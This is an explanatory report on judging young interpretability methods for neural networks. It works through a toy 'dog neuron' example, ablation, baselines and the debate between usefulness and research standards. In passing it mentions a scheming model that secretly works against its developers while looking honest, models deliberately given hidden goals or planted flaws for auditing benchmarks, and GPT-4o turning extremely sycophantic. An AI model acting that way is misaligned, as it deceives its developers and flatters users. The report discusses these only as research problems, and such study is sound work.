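# How to judge early-stage interpretability methods for neural networks

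## What it means to judge an interpretability method

Neural networks are the kind of program behind modern image recognisers and chatbots. Engineers design how a network learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the attempt to find out what a network has learned and what makes it act as it does, which we cannot determine from its outputs alone. An interpretability method is any procedure that turns a network's inputs, internal activity or stored numbers into a claim about how the network works.

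Barez and colleagues begin their history of interpretability with Minsky and Papert, who in 1969 studied which functions particular networks could represent. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the layers of an image network and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers catalogued what information they could read out of language networks, and by mid-2024 they were extracting concepts from models with billions of adjustable numbers. Many current methods are still at an early stage, in that nobody has yet established their assumptions, failure modes or range of use. Some will prove to be dead ends, where further work yields neither better understanding nor better tools. Researchers disagree about how to identify the dead ends and about what to demand of a method at this stage.

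### The parts of a small network

A network that sorts photographs into dogs, cats and cars takes in the brightness values of the pixels and outputs three scores, one for each category. The highest score is its answer. The network computes these scores through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant) and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The number it outputs for a given photograph is its activation. A weight is a stored number that sets the strength of one connection, and training adjusts the weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every photograph.

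Suppose neuron 3, in the last layer before the scores, receives activations of 0.9 and 0.4 from two neurons below it, through weights of 1 and −0.5. Leaving out the constant, its own activation is max(0, 1 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7. It feeds the dog score through a weight of 2 and the cat score through a weight of −0.5, so it adds 1.4 to the dog score and subtracts 0.35 from the cat score. With the other neurons' contributions included, the scores are 1.9 for dog, 0.8 for cat and 0.1 for car, so the network outputs "dog".

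These numbers are hard to interpret, but anyone with access to the network can read all of them. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that a neuroscientist may need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals in minutes.

Researchers call a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a dog here" or "this edge curves", a feature. Real networks often don't seem to have one neuron for each feature, though that would be the simplest arrangement. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for lay readers, mentions a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When one neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, it is called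 polysemantic. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. In the same essay's illustration, two neurons represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 stand for "dog", and 1 and 0.5 stand for "apple", but two concepts present at once can add up to something that looks like a third. If networks work this way, researchers need to look for directions, meaning patterns of activation across many neurons. The hypothesis is disputed, and *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi, follows the argument that broke out over it in October 2026.

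Language models also contain components called attention heads. For each word, an attention head computes how much to draw on each of the words before it, then copies over a weighted mix of their information. If a second imaginary network read the caption "The dog chased its tail", one head might, at the word "its", put 0.7 of its weight on "dog" and spread the remaining 0.3 over the other earlier words. This would move information about the dog to the position of "its", where the network can use it. Researchers try to explain the roles of heads in much the same way as they try to explain neurons.

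### No correct answer to compare with

The image network itself is easy to grade because people have labelled the photographs, but an explanation of neuron 3 has no label to check against, because nobody wrote the rule that the neuron follows. We would like to measure the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the network actually computes, but there is usually no direct way to do so. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, cites a figure of 44.1% for the share of people who named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a main bottleneck in their work.

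Researchers therefore fall back on substitutes. The easiest is to ask whether an explanation sounds right. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes plausibility scores, which rate how coherent and reasonable an explanation appears to common sense. A false account of neuron 3 could score very well. Another substitute is an internal measure, which scores a method on its own objective. For instance, if a method compresses the network's activity into a short list of features, one can check how accurately that list reconstructs the original activity. But a list can reconstruct the activity well and still misdescribe what the features do.

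A third way to get a known answer is to train a model to contain a mechanism or flaw that the experimenters know. The benchmark in *Pando* (2026) uses models built around a known decision tree, a flow chart of simple questions. Its baseline, the simplest competing way to do the same job, is to question the model from outside. Each interpretability method is scored by how much it improves on the baseline's predictions of the model's behaviour in new cases. *Pando* points out that in earlier tests, where investigators had to recover a secret hidden in a model, outside questioning could do so well that the interpretability method's contribution was hard to isolate. The weakness of this approach is that a planted mechanism may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

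A null model is a case with nothing to find, such as an untrained copy of the image network with random weights. A sound method should find nothing there. If it still finds a dog neuron, then finding one in the trained network is much weaker evidence that the network has one.

### One dog neuron, examined four times

Say that a researcher suspects neuron 3 of being a "dog neuron". The evidence for this can come in very different strengths.

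The researcher might begin by having a program adjust random pixels until neuron 3 is as active as possible. The resulting picture shows something like a snout and a drooping ear. This suggests a hypothesis but provides little evidence for it, because people readily see faces and animals in vague shapes, and the picture shows only what excites the neuron most, not what excites it moderately. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that methods built on this kind of intuition had in some cases already caused illusory progress. They wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but as a starting point for hypotheses clear enough to be proved wrong.

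Next, the researcher runs 200 photographs through the network. Neuron 3 is strongly active on 92 of the 100 dogs and on 8 of the 100 other pictures, so its activation evidently carries information about dogs. But if most of the dogs in the collection stand on grass, a neuron that detects grass would produce nearly the same numbers. Testing neuron 3 on photographs of dogs on sofas and of empty lawns would show whether it responds to dogs or to grass. Even then, the correlation wouldn't show whether the rest of the network uses that information. In the conversation with Mounk, Bau reduces much of the field to two questions, what a network knows and what it uses, and correlation helps answer only the first.

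Real labels often rest on similar evidence. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, has an entry for a feature in Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. The feature is not a single neuron and was found by a separate method. The entry labels it "references to dogs and related concepts", lists it as active 0.099% of the time, and includes the output words it promotes most, nearly all of which are forms of "dog". The word list adds information about the feature's effect on outputs, but it does not show how much the model's answers depend on the feature in practice.

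The researcher can test what the network uses through ablation, which means removing or replacing part of its activity to see what depends on it. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described this to Lorica in *Generative AI in the Real World* as switching a part off and checking whether the model stops doing the thing in question. For the photograph above, setting neuron 3 to zero lowers the dog score by 1.4, to 0.5, and raises the cat score by 0.35, to 1.15, so the network now answers "cat". Unlike the picture and the correlation, this result is causal evidence that the network uses neuron 3.

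But the result depends on the replacement value. Zero may be an unusual value for this neuron, so many researchers would instead use its average activation over all photographs. If that average is 0.3, the dog score drops only to 1.1 and the cat score rises only to 1.0, so the network still answers "dog" and the neuron looks helpful rather than decisive. A lack of effect can also mislead, because a second neuron may do the same job and compensate for the missing one. A positive result shows that dog answers depend on neuron 3, but not that "dog" is the right label for it. A neuron that detects drooping ears would also pass until someone tried the test on dogs with upright ears, such as huskies.

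Finally, the researcher can use the claim to predict or change the network's behavior. If neuron 3 responds to drooping ears, the network should miss dogs with upright ears, and the researcher can predict which new photographs it will get wrong. The researcher can also change the neuron deliberately. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports a well-known example in a language model. Anthropic researchers boosted a feature corresponding to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model worked the bridge into its answers, even when it was irrelevant, until they reversed the boost. This is strong evidence that the feature has something to do with the bridge. It doesn't show that the method is a good tool, because a written instruction to keep mentioning the bridge might work as well with far less effort. For the image network, the method should be compared with collecting a few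 hundred photographs of huskies and training the network a little longer.

### Two standards

The tool standard requires a method to do a useful task better than simpler alternatives. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, sets out a recent version. It recommends organising research around proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that track progress towards a larger goal. One example is working out the hidden goal of a model that researchers have deliberately given one. The essay advises researchers to start with the simplest methods available, such as prompting (asking the model in words) and probing (training a small classifier on its activations), and to design something new only after those have failed. It also allows research driven by curiosity, provided that the work has a time limit and is checked on a proxy task at the end.

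The research standard requires a method to produce new, testable claims about networks that survive the tests, whether or not the claims are useful yet. A commenter on the essay *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* defends this standard by arguing that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. The standard is not obviously softer than one based on usefulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) breaks the research standard into falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and rates four common families of methods on each. None meets all three criteria. It rates probing as reproducible and "maybe" on the other two, while attention-based explanations fail all three.

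A result can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose the drooping-ear account of neuron 3 holds up under every ablation and correctly predicts which dogs the network will miss, but the engineer with the husky photographs fixes the problem sooner. The method then succeeds by the research standard but fails by the tool standard, because the baseline was faster. Conversely, a small classifier on the network's activations might be a good tool because it flags most of the network's mistakes, but teach its makers little because nobody can say what it is detecting.

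Many researchers want interpretability to serve both scientific and engineering aims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as running in parallel. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) proposes tiers of evaluation instead of a single standard, and even the lowest tier requires both an accurate description of the system and relevance to the people concerned. Others doubt that analysis is worth much at present. In Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts describes a moderate version of this view, which holds that messy trial and error takes fewer resources than deeper theory while the field is this young. He calls this a "wait and see" position and says that if he held it, he would hope someone else was doing the work.

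### Pursuing, believing and relying

Some of the dispute comes from treating three decisions as one. A funder or doctoral student has to decide whether a method deserves more work, a reader has to decide whether to believe its results, and a company about to release a model has to decide whether to rely on the method when a mistake would do harm. Barez and colleagues list the corresponding risks separately: opportunity costs, false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding, and failure under deployment.

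Weak evidence can justify pursuing a claim. The picture of the snout is a good enough reason to spend an afternoon checking whether neuron 3 detects dogs, though a poor reason to believe that it does. The decision to pursue is also a matter of degree. The writer of the comment that mentions Galileo thought the case for interpretability sufficient but still suspected that too many junior researchers were choosing it. Belief depends on how the claim has done in tests that could have refuted it. Reliance usually requires more than belief, because a true claim may be incomplete. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda raises the worry that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, since the neuron could play a different role in combination with others. Occasionally reliance requires less than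 belief, since a monitor with a long record of catching errors may be worth using even if the theory behind it is wrong.

A verdict on a claim, a method, or a line of work therefore does not settle the other two. If neuron 3 turns out to respond to grass, one claim is false, but the method that produced it may still be worth pursuing, particularly if its own follow-up test revealed the mistake. If a method loses to its baseline this year, that is a strong reason not to rely on it but a much weaker reason to doubt its findings. Calling a whole line of work a dead end is a forecast about what more effort would bring, and later evidence can overturn it.

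The next sections present the arguments for each standard and the criteria that researchers have proposed for telling promising methods from dead ends. The report then tests those criteria on seven cases: saliency maps, linear probes, single neurons, circuits, sparse autoencoders, experiments with planted flaws, and the use of young methods in audits of released models. The conclusion assesses which criteria the cases support.

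## The arguments for the two standards

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, argued for the tool standard in a series of twelve essays written from what he called an engineer's perspective. A database of the field already listed 5,199 papers, and Casper had helped survey more than 300 works on the internals of networks, yet engineers rarely used interpretability tools in real applications. He blamed this mainly on a lack of engineering rigour, especially in how researchers evaluated their own work.

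### Usefulness as the measure

Casper's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Nobody has an answer key for an ordinary trained network, so researchers cannot check directly whether an explanation is right.
- The usual substitutes, intuition and home-made measures, let wrong explanations pass.
- A practical task gives a result that the researcher cannot argue away. (Casper mostly takes this for granted.)
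- Researchers should therefore call an interpretation good to the extent that it is useful, and compare it with every other way of doing the same job.

A researcher who sees the snout that excites neuron 3 and does no further testing has treated a hypothesis as a conclusion. Casper found this habit in the formal criteria of two published evaluation frameworks, which scored explanations for "persuadability". One of them defined the term by subjective satisfaction. He also expected the habit to misdirect the field through Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people aim at the measure. People grasp simple mechanisms most easily, so a field that rewards satisfying explanations will develop methods that explain simple mechanisms. It will also produce many cherry-picked examples, which show a method at its best, while safety work depends on the method's average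 or worst-case performance.

He did not think quantifying the result was enough either. As an example, he cited a 2021 paper in which he and his colleagues had judged ways of grouping neurons solely by proxy measures. Other researchers relied on internal measures. Because researchers usually devised their own evaluation for each paper, they could choose one that made their technique look good.

To avoid choosing examples that suited him, Casper searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, for "interpretability" in the title. He found four. None of them connected its method to anything of practical value, and one paper described its results as "obviously better" than the alternatives. Four papers are a small sample, and a title search misses work that goes by other names. The count also can't justify the tool standard, because a paper that aims at something other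 than practical use will fail it automatically. It does show that a leading conference accepted interpretability papers without a practical test. Casper added that the four papers were not necessarily bad or uninteresting.

His example of adequate evidence concerns a neuron suspected of detecting dogs, where he is satisfied once someone ablates it and runs another experiment. The ablation tests a claim rather than doing a job an engineer needed done, and a defender of the research standard would ask for the same evidence. The two standards differ only on the later question of whether an easier method would have worked as well.

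### Should young methods get a curve of their own?

Casper answered that question with a parable. In 2015 a Google image classifier labelled many photographs of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who want to fix this error. Alice, a skilled analyst of networks, identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces and supports her account with five kinds of evidence. When a colleague edits the model based on her account, it starts to classify many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training photographs, notices that few of them show Black people, and suggests more representative data. Retraining the model on such data mostly solves the problem.

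Casper concluded that different classes of solution should be judged by the same standard. To an engineer, a test score, an observation about the data and a detailed account of a circuit (a set of connected components that together do one job) are interchangeable, and each is worth as much as it helps. Casper allowed that Alice's work might lead to something later.

The parable's ending is invented, so it can't show how often Bob wins in practice. A reader pointed out that Google's remedy, still in use in 2018, was to stop the product from labelling anything as a gorilla. This was cruder than either imagined fix. It presumably left in place whatever made the model confuse the photographs, and it gave no information about where else the model would fail.

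Casper had asked his readers for other cases in which people judge techniques by separate standards, and one reader suggested electric cars. Early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except theoretical promise, but people judged them separately, and the reader thought the results had justified this leniency. He conceded that a consumer market differs from a set of tools for engineers. A more important difference here is that everyone agreed to measure cars by range, price and speed, so anyone could see the gap closing. Interpretability researchers have no such agreed measures, and if they also grade themselves leniently, nobody can tell whether the gap is closing. The example supports further work on a method that still performs worse than the alternatives, but it doesn't justify failing to measure how much worse.

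Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, is a harsher critic who doubts that the field deserved the attention it got. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an essay giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Hendrycks commented that he had been sceptical for years and had therefore left interpretability out of his list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. In his view, the approach had dominated for years because the community deferred too much to admired figures, and the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

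The essay supports only part of this. Its authors did abandon the ambitious goal, but they also reported useful results from partial understanding and kept working with the internals of models. One correct forecast also doesn't help much with the next case unless the reasons behind it still apply, and in the comment Hendrycks mostly points to his earlier writings for those reasons. His criticism does establish that leniency has a downside, because talented researchers who spend years on a favoured approach have less time for its rivals.

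### Does anything else do the job better?

Casper's argument counts against existing methods only if simpler tools usually work better. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* argues that they do, and that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. Its main example is induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what came next the last time. Language models acquire this ability suddenly during training. According to the essay, researchers discovered this jump in ability by tracking the model's error and asking it to copy random sequences, and interpretability only showed that the jump coincided with the appearance of the heads. The essay makes the same complaint about grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples. There too, researchers saw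 the effect before they explained it.

This objection is a problem for the research standard as well as the tool standard, because a method that only explains what people have already found by other means makes few predictions that could fail.

Christopher Potts answers a similar complaint in his August 2025 Stanford essay by listing improvements that came out of interpretability. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing a network's decisions to build a leading image classifier. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design better versions of state space models, a competing kind of language model.

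But Potts defines the field broadly. He counts free-form, ad hoc study of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes it easy to credit the field with progress. On safety, he uses a narrower measure and concedes that he has no success story. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. People detected the problem from the model's behaviour, traced the causes through free-form analysis, and fixed them by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, none of this work involved analysing the model's circuits or activations.

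He then says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, and would also invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. These choices are consistent because he applies the tool standard when deciding whether to rely on a method and a more patient standard when deciding whether to pursue one.

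### Darwin, Einstein and the missing baselines

The most explicit defence of the research standard came in an exchange with Jacob Hilton, whom *Returning to ARC* identifies as vice-president of research at the Alignment Research Center. Hilton had published an overview of the centre's programme, which looks for a mathematical definition of an explanation so that computers can find explanations of networks automatically. A commenter with a background in mathematics praised much of the work but doubted that this one idea could support so large a programme. Hilton defended the mathematical approach partly by criticising the alternative, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the actual steps of a network's computation. He said it had yielded "very little in the way of beating baselines at downstream tasks".

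The commenter accepted the fact but rejected the metric. He wrote that most science would not count as progress by that measure. Darwin would have earned no credit until breeders used his ideas to improve crops, and Einstein none until the atomic bomb. The commenter proposed asking instead whether researchers had come to understand the inside of networks better or had made non-obvious, falsifiable predictions. He thought they clearly had, citing strong evidence of meaningful features in superposition, knowledge of the rough shape of some circuits that do arithmetic and copying, and rough ideas about certain higher-level mechanisms.

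Hilton had not quite said what the commenter was arguing against. He concluded from the missing victories that mechanistic interpretability remained "largely unproven", applied the same description to his own programme, and recommended spreading effort across several approaches. One of the centre's own studies illustrates the point. Its researchers tried to estimate how often small language models would produce very rare outputs. Their method beat simple random sampling but did not beat a direct search for inputs that trigger the output. Both sides could accept this result and still want the work to continue. (The centre's programme has also changed since. The writer of a newer post for ARC, as the centre calls itself, notes that Hilton's overview leaves out much of what the centre now considers central.)

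A second commenter then attacked the examples themselves. He agreed that single neurons do more than one thing and that a network represents more things than it has dimensions, meaning independent numbers at a given point in its processing. But people would have predicted both without looking inside a model, he argued, since networks could hardly work otherwise. He added that interpretability researchers were the ones who had suggested that each neuron might stand for one thing, and that this suggestion now looked worse than the default guess that networks are hard to take apart. (The argument of October 2026 has reopened that last question.)

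If he is right, the supposed discovery is weak evidence of progress even if it is true. The research standard requires new claims, and a claim that everyone would have made beforehand is not new. In response, the first commenter restated what he meant. He said the evidence showed that features are sparse, meaning each is inactive on most inputs. When researchers search for sparse directions in a network's activity, people find the results much easier to interpret than those of principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which the data vary most. He had expected principal component analysis to do better, at least for the most important features, so he learned something from the result.

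His critic replied that each sparse feature accounts for only a tiny fraction of what a model does, and that both techniques score approximately zero when judged by how much of a model's performance human-written explanations can reproduce. The first commenter granted this, and also that the finding might reflect what people find interpretable as much as it reflects networks. His critic called the success of sparsity reasonably, though not totally, predictable.

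What was first presented as strong evidence for superposition ended up as a modest surprise about one family of techniques. The research standard worked here, because applying it reduced an inflated claim to one the evidence could support. But the exchange also shows that the standard needs a baseline, because a successful prediction is weak evidence for a method until someone has asked what a well-informed person would have guessed without it.

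### What the historical examples can support

Appeals to history are common throughout this debate. Besides Darwin and Einstein, the examples include fields that Potts lists in the Stanford essay. He has seen neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) go from unfashionable or marginal to central within his own career. He adds number theory, which had no obvious use until modern encryption, and information theory, which had none until digital communication. Because he has seen so many reversals, Potts worries about steering people away from something important, but he recommends only judging claim by claim instead of dismissing entire areas.

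The examples refute the argument that a field without applications today will never have any. They can't show that such a field is likely to succeed, because they include only fields that succeeded and none that failed. Suppose that 10 of every 100 young research programmes eventually succeed, and that all 100 start out without practical uses. Then learning that a programme has no uses leaves its chance of success at 10%. An early sign raises that chance only if it is more common among successes than among failures. If 8 of the 10 successes and only 9 of the 90 failures have a certain sign, a programme with that sign has an 8 in 17 chance of success, or about 47%. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the debate offers real ones.

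In the exchange with Hilton, the commenter who invoked Darwin also used the physicist Stephen Wolfram's work as a warning, comparing Hilton's diagram to a theory of everything that depends on one unproven idea. Hilton admitted that many outsiders would see the resemblance. Wolfram published a 1,200-page book in 2002 arguing that nature runs on very simple computational rules. Scientific American reports that it was an instant bestseller and received glowing reviews, but found few converts among scientists. When Wolfram's team later resumed the project, an online defender suggested that it was perhaps too early to demand so much rigour. Defenders of interpretability make the same plea. Having few converts does not refute Wolfram's ideas, and they may yet do better. But defenders of any programme can ask for patience, so the plea does not help us tell promising programmes from unpromising ones.

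Darwin's and Einstein's theories had evidence behind them as well as time to develop. In 1919, astronomers measured starlight bending around the Sun as Einstein's theory predicted, so physicists had good reason to accept relativity a quarter of a century before the atomic bomb. The analogy therefore supports only the demanding form of the research standard, in which a method that has not yet produced tools must make predictions that come true.

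Supporters of practical tests can also appeal to history. A reader of the Google DeepMind essay cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms gain status by being "more successful than their competitors" at a few problems that practitioners consider acute. This fits Casper's demand for comparison quite well, but it doesn't settle which problems to use, since practitioners can consider a purely theoretical puzzle acute.

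### Knowledge that outlasts current models

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives a reason for patience that doesn't rely on examples from past sciences. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 as his personal opinion, he defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. He argues that some hypotheses about a model are hard to tell apart from the outside. For example, a scheming model, which secretly works against its developers, may behave just like an honest one. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing one value at a time, and understanding it to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

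Gao also argues that the most advanced systems will probably look very different from current models, so methods whose success nobody can explain may stop working without warning. He compares using such methods to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes would break it. If this is right, a method that performs worse than its baseline on today's models might still be the better one to develop, because the baseline may not work on future systems.

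The argument depends on whether the knowledge itself carries over. The Google DeepMind essay says that it is hard to work out what will transfer to future systems, and that much current interpretability research probably won't. It recommends giving priority to topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different network designs. Gao needs an understanding general enough to outlast the models it came from, and a detailed map of one small model could easily fail that test.

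A commenter argued that the goal of full understanding is out of reach if it means that a person can answer any question about a system, because models absorb more detail about the world than one person can hold in mind. Gao might reply that the person only needs to answer one question at a time and can look up the relevant detail. But to be certain of the answer, that person must still rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn it. If good approximate arguments are enough, the commenter no longer saw what made the vision ambitious. He also noted the practical problem that other parts of a model can compensate when one part is ablated. Even so, he wanted the work to continue as part of a wider portfolio, since much of it seemed more likely than other approaches to remain valid for very different systems.

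Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of. He takes this as a sign of health because it leaves plenty of room for improvement, and he proposes working through a series of weaker measures that gradually become stricter. A young science and a dead end would both score zero on the strictest measures, but progress on the weaker ones could distinguish them, provided that nobody chooses those measures for the results they give. Gao also recognises that stricter tests tend to produce less impressive-looking papers, so he wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

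Another commenter defended Gao's side by proposing that "promising" should mean that a line of work could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Basic research can take that long, but a claim that work is promising in this sense is very hard to disprove before the ten years are over. Anyone who adopts this definition should therefore say what should have happened by year two or three.

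### A field without a scoreboard

Zach Furman, who also writes about the field's methods, agrees with neither side. He thinks that those who demand benchmarks and those who ask for patience both overlook why the rest of machine learning can be careless. Researchers who try to make models more capable have public benchmarks that tie their work to a known truth, for example by measuring the share of images that a network labels correctly. They can try things quickly and with weak statistics because, in his phrase, "one number silently kills bad ideas". Interpretability has no such number, so he argues that researchers who adopt the same loose habits will mislead themselves, and others will spend years correcting their mistakes. He thinks this has already happened with saliency maps (pictures of which pixels mattered to a decision), the study of single neurons, and sparse autoencoders (a method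 for splitting activity into features), though he conceded that the verdict might be a bit harsh on the last of these.

His evidence that people are easily misled comes from a study of the 6502, an old microprocessor whose workings engineers know completely. The experimenters applied standard neuroscience methods to it, disabling parts (ablation), recording what each part responded to and looking for simple patterns in the whole chip. These analyses produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip works. Ablation was among the methods that failed, which is a reason not to treat its results as conclusive.

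Furman concludes that researchers need strict habits from the start because no outside check will catch their errors. Before publishing, they should ask how they might be fooling themselves and which concrete test would reveal it. He sees a field's immaturity as the reason it needs strict standards, though people often cite immaturity as a reason for leniency. But he is vague about what the standards should be. He suggests borrowing from mature sciences "like physics or neuroscience", although the tools of neuroscience gave misleading results in the chip study.

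A commenter who had worked on such a benchmark proposed planted mechanisms as a remedy. Furman welcomed the idea but described a dilemma. If researchers train a model realistically, they can't be sure that it learned the mechanism they expected. If they force it to learn a particular mechanism, the mechanism or the training may be unrealistic. He thought the problem could be solved, but that researchers could never trust the benchmark's scores as blindly as they trust scores in ordinary machine learning. Casper, like Furman, objects to evaluations that researchers invent for their own papers, but he expects good benchmarks to drive progress, while Furman expects them to need constant supervision.

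In a second reply, a commenter dismissed the whole field, arguing that it answers no important questions and that running a network is already a perfectly good way to predict what it will do. But running a network only shows how it behaves on inputs someone has thought to try, so it doesn't help with a rare trigger that nobody has thought of. Casper built his own benchmark around this kind of failure.

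### Explore or exploit

People who agree on what counts as good evidence can still disagree about how much time to spend on methods that already work and how much to spend on ideas that will probably fail but might turn out to be much better. The discussion beneath the Google DeepMind essay was mostly about what researchers would lose by adopting its proxy tasks and its time limits on curiosity-driven research.

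Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to asking for a theory of change, an advance account of how research will lead to some benefit. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and certainly not before they had invented them. If they had considered only plans that would produce benefits within ten years, he said, they would have worked with a sense of scarcity that discourages deep inquiry. Ngo feared that a generation of researchers had settled for marginal gains and stopped trying to solve the whole problem. He later clarified that his harshest criticism was of other kinds of safety work, and that he considered the team's approach more principled.

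Rohin Shah, whom the essay acknowledges as an influence, replied that Ngo was treating a disagreement as a loss of nerve, because some people believe many small steps can reduce the risks substantially. Shah added that the vast majority of the world's progress happens this way, so anyone who thinks small steps can succeed should generally prefer them.

We can't infer from either argument how many people should do each kind of work. Ngo's examples show that a strict demand for foreseeable benefits would have excluded some of the greatest discoveries, but like Potts's examples, they include only work that succeeded. Shah may be right that small steps account for most progress, but most researchers probably take small steps, so these could account for most progress even if each bold attempt were worth more on average. The next researcher needs to compare how much one more person would add to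 each kind of work, which depends on how many people already do it.

The essay had already made much the same point as this objection. It allowed that undirected research may well produce the most important insights, that its own advice might sacrifice some of them, and that some fraction of the field should do such research anyway. The team disagreed about how large that fraction should be. But they expected curiosity-driven work to attract too many people regardless of its value, because researchers enjoy it, so they thought the next person to choose should probably lean towards practical work. The essay gave no count to support this, and the team found it "pretty hard to tell" whether the ambitious approach really was overcrowded.

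They also described the time limit in milder terms than their critics did. A researcher may continue past two weeks if there are signs of progress, as long as the decision is deliberate. A proxy task need not have any practical use. When a project aims to understand something, the task can be a falsifiable prediction that follows from the researcher's hypothesis, provided that the understanding serves the larger goal. Darwin's theory would have passed the first part of that test before it had any practical use. Ngo was worried about the second part, because Darwin might not have been able to tell a funder what larger goal his theory served.

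## Criteria proposed for telling promising methods from dead ends

Philosophers of science debated when to stay with an unproven idea long before language models existed. Kuhn described a mature science as working under one paradigm at a time. According to *Lecture 14* (2020), a set of university course slides, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan developed theories in the 1970s of paradigm-like frameworks that need not dominate a field or inspire faith-like commitment. Interpretability fits their theories better than Kuhn's, because several approaches compete and none has won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* links Kuhn's paradigms with consensus, Lakatos's research programmes with novel predictions and Laudan's research traditions with solved problems.

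### Lakatos and the limits of patience

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a core that its members agree to protect. When a prediction fails, they leave the core alone and change one of the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if such changes keep predicting new facts and at least some of the predictions come true. He called it degenerating if the changes only explain facts that were already known.

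Astronomers tried to repair Newton's theory of gravity by proposing unseen planets, which worked for Uranus but not for Mercury. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path the theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where to look. They found Neptune in 1846. Mercury was straying too, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's path without it. Both proposals made the theory fit the observations, and astronomers could tell which was right only by searching for the planets.

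Interpretability researchers make similar repairs. Suppose a researcher ablates neuron 3, sees no change in the network's answer, and explains that a second neuron took over. By Lakatos's criterion, the explanation has little value until the researcher finds the second neuron and shows that ablating both changes the answer.

Lakatos also wanted critics to treat young programmes leniently. He thought a programme could survive a failed prediction but could be displaced by a better rival. One of his examples was the chemist William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5, and more careful measurements did not bring it closer to a whole number. About a century later, scientists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes (forms of the same element with different masses), each with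 a mass close to a whole number. A chemist could reasonably have given up on Prout's idea in 1850, but would have missed something important by doing so.

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and persistent critic, objected that leniency without a time limit gives no way to decide when to abandon a programme. A degenerating programme may always be about to recover, so if waiting was reasonable last year, it is hard to say why waiting another year would not be. Yet any fixed limit would be arbitrary and might have ended work on ideas like Prout's. Lakatos conceded that a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, provided that he admitted how badly it was doing. Journals could still refuse to publish his papers, and foundations could refuse to give him money.

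This reply no longer offers individuals guidance on what to work on, but it still usefully requires everyone to keep an honest public record so that others can decide for themselves. For an interpretability method, that record would have to include the ablations that had no effect and the comparisons in which another method did better.

### Laudan's two decisions

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan distinguished accepting an idea, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it. He thought scientists should accept the research tradition (a family of related theories) that has so far solved the most important problems, after counting its unresolved difficulties against it. But he thought they could reasonably pursue one that is progressing faster than its rivals, even if it has solved much less in total.

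For example, suppose that two years ago prompting found 60 of 100 flaws that testers had planted in a set of models, while a new interpretability method found 5. Today prompting finds 64 and the new method finds 25. An auditor should still use prompting, but a doctoral student has a good reason to work on the new method. If both kept improving at their current rates, the new method would catch up in about five years. This projection is unreliable, because the first flaws a method finds are often the easiest, and two measurements are weak evidence of a trend.

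The example also assumes that everyone agrees on the 100 flaws. Laudan's criterion needs a list of problems and a sense of how much each one matters, and interpretability researchers have no accepted list. Many of their own proposals are attempts to decide what should be on it.

### Levels of evaluation and the use case

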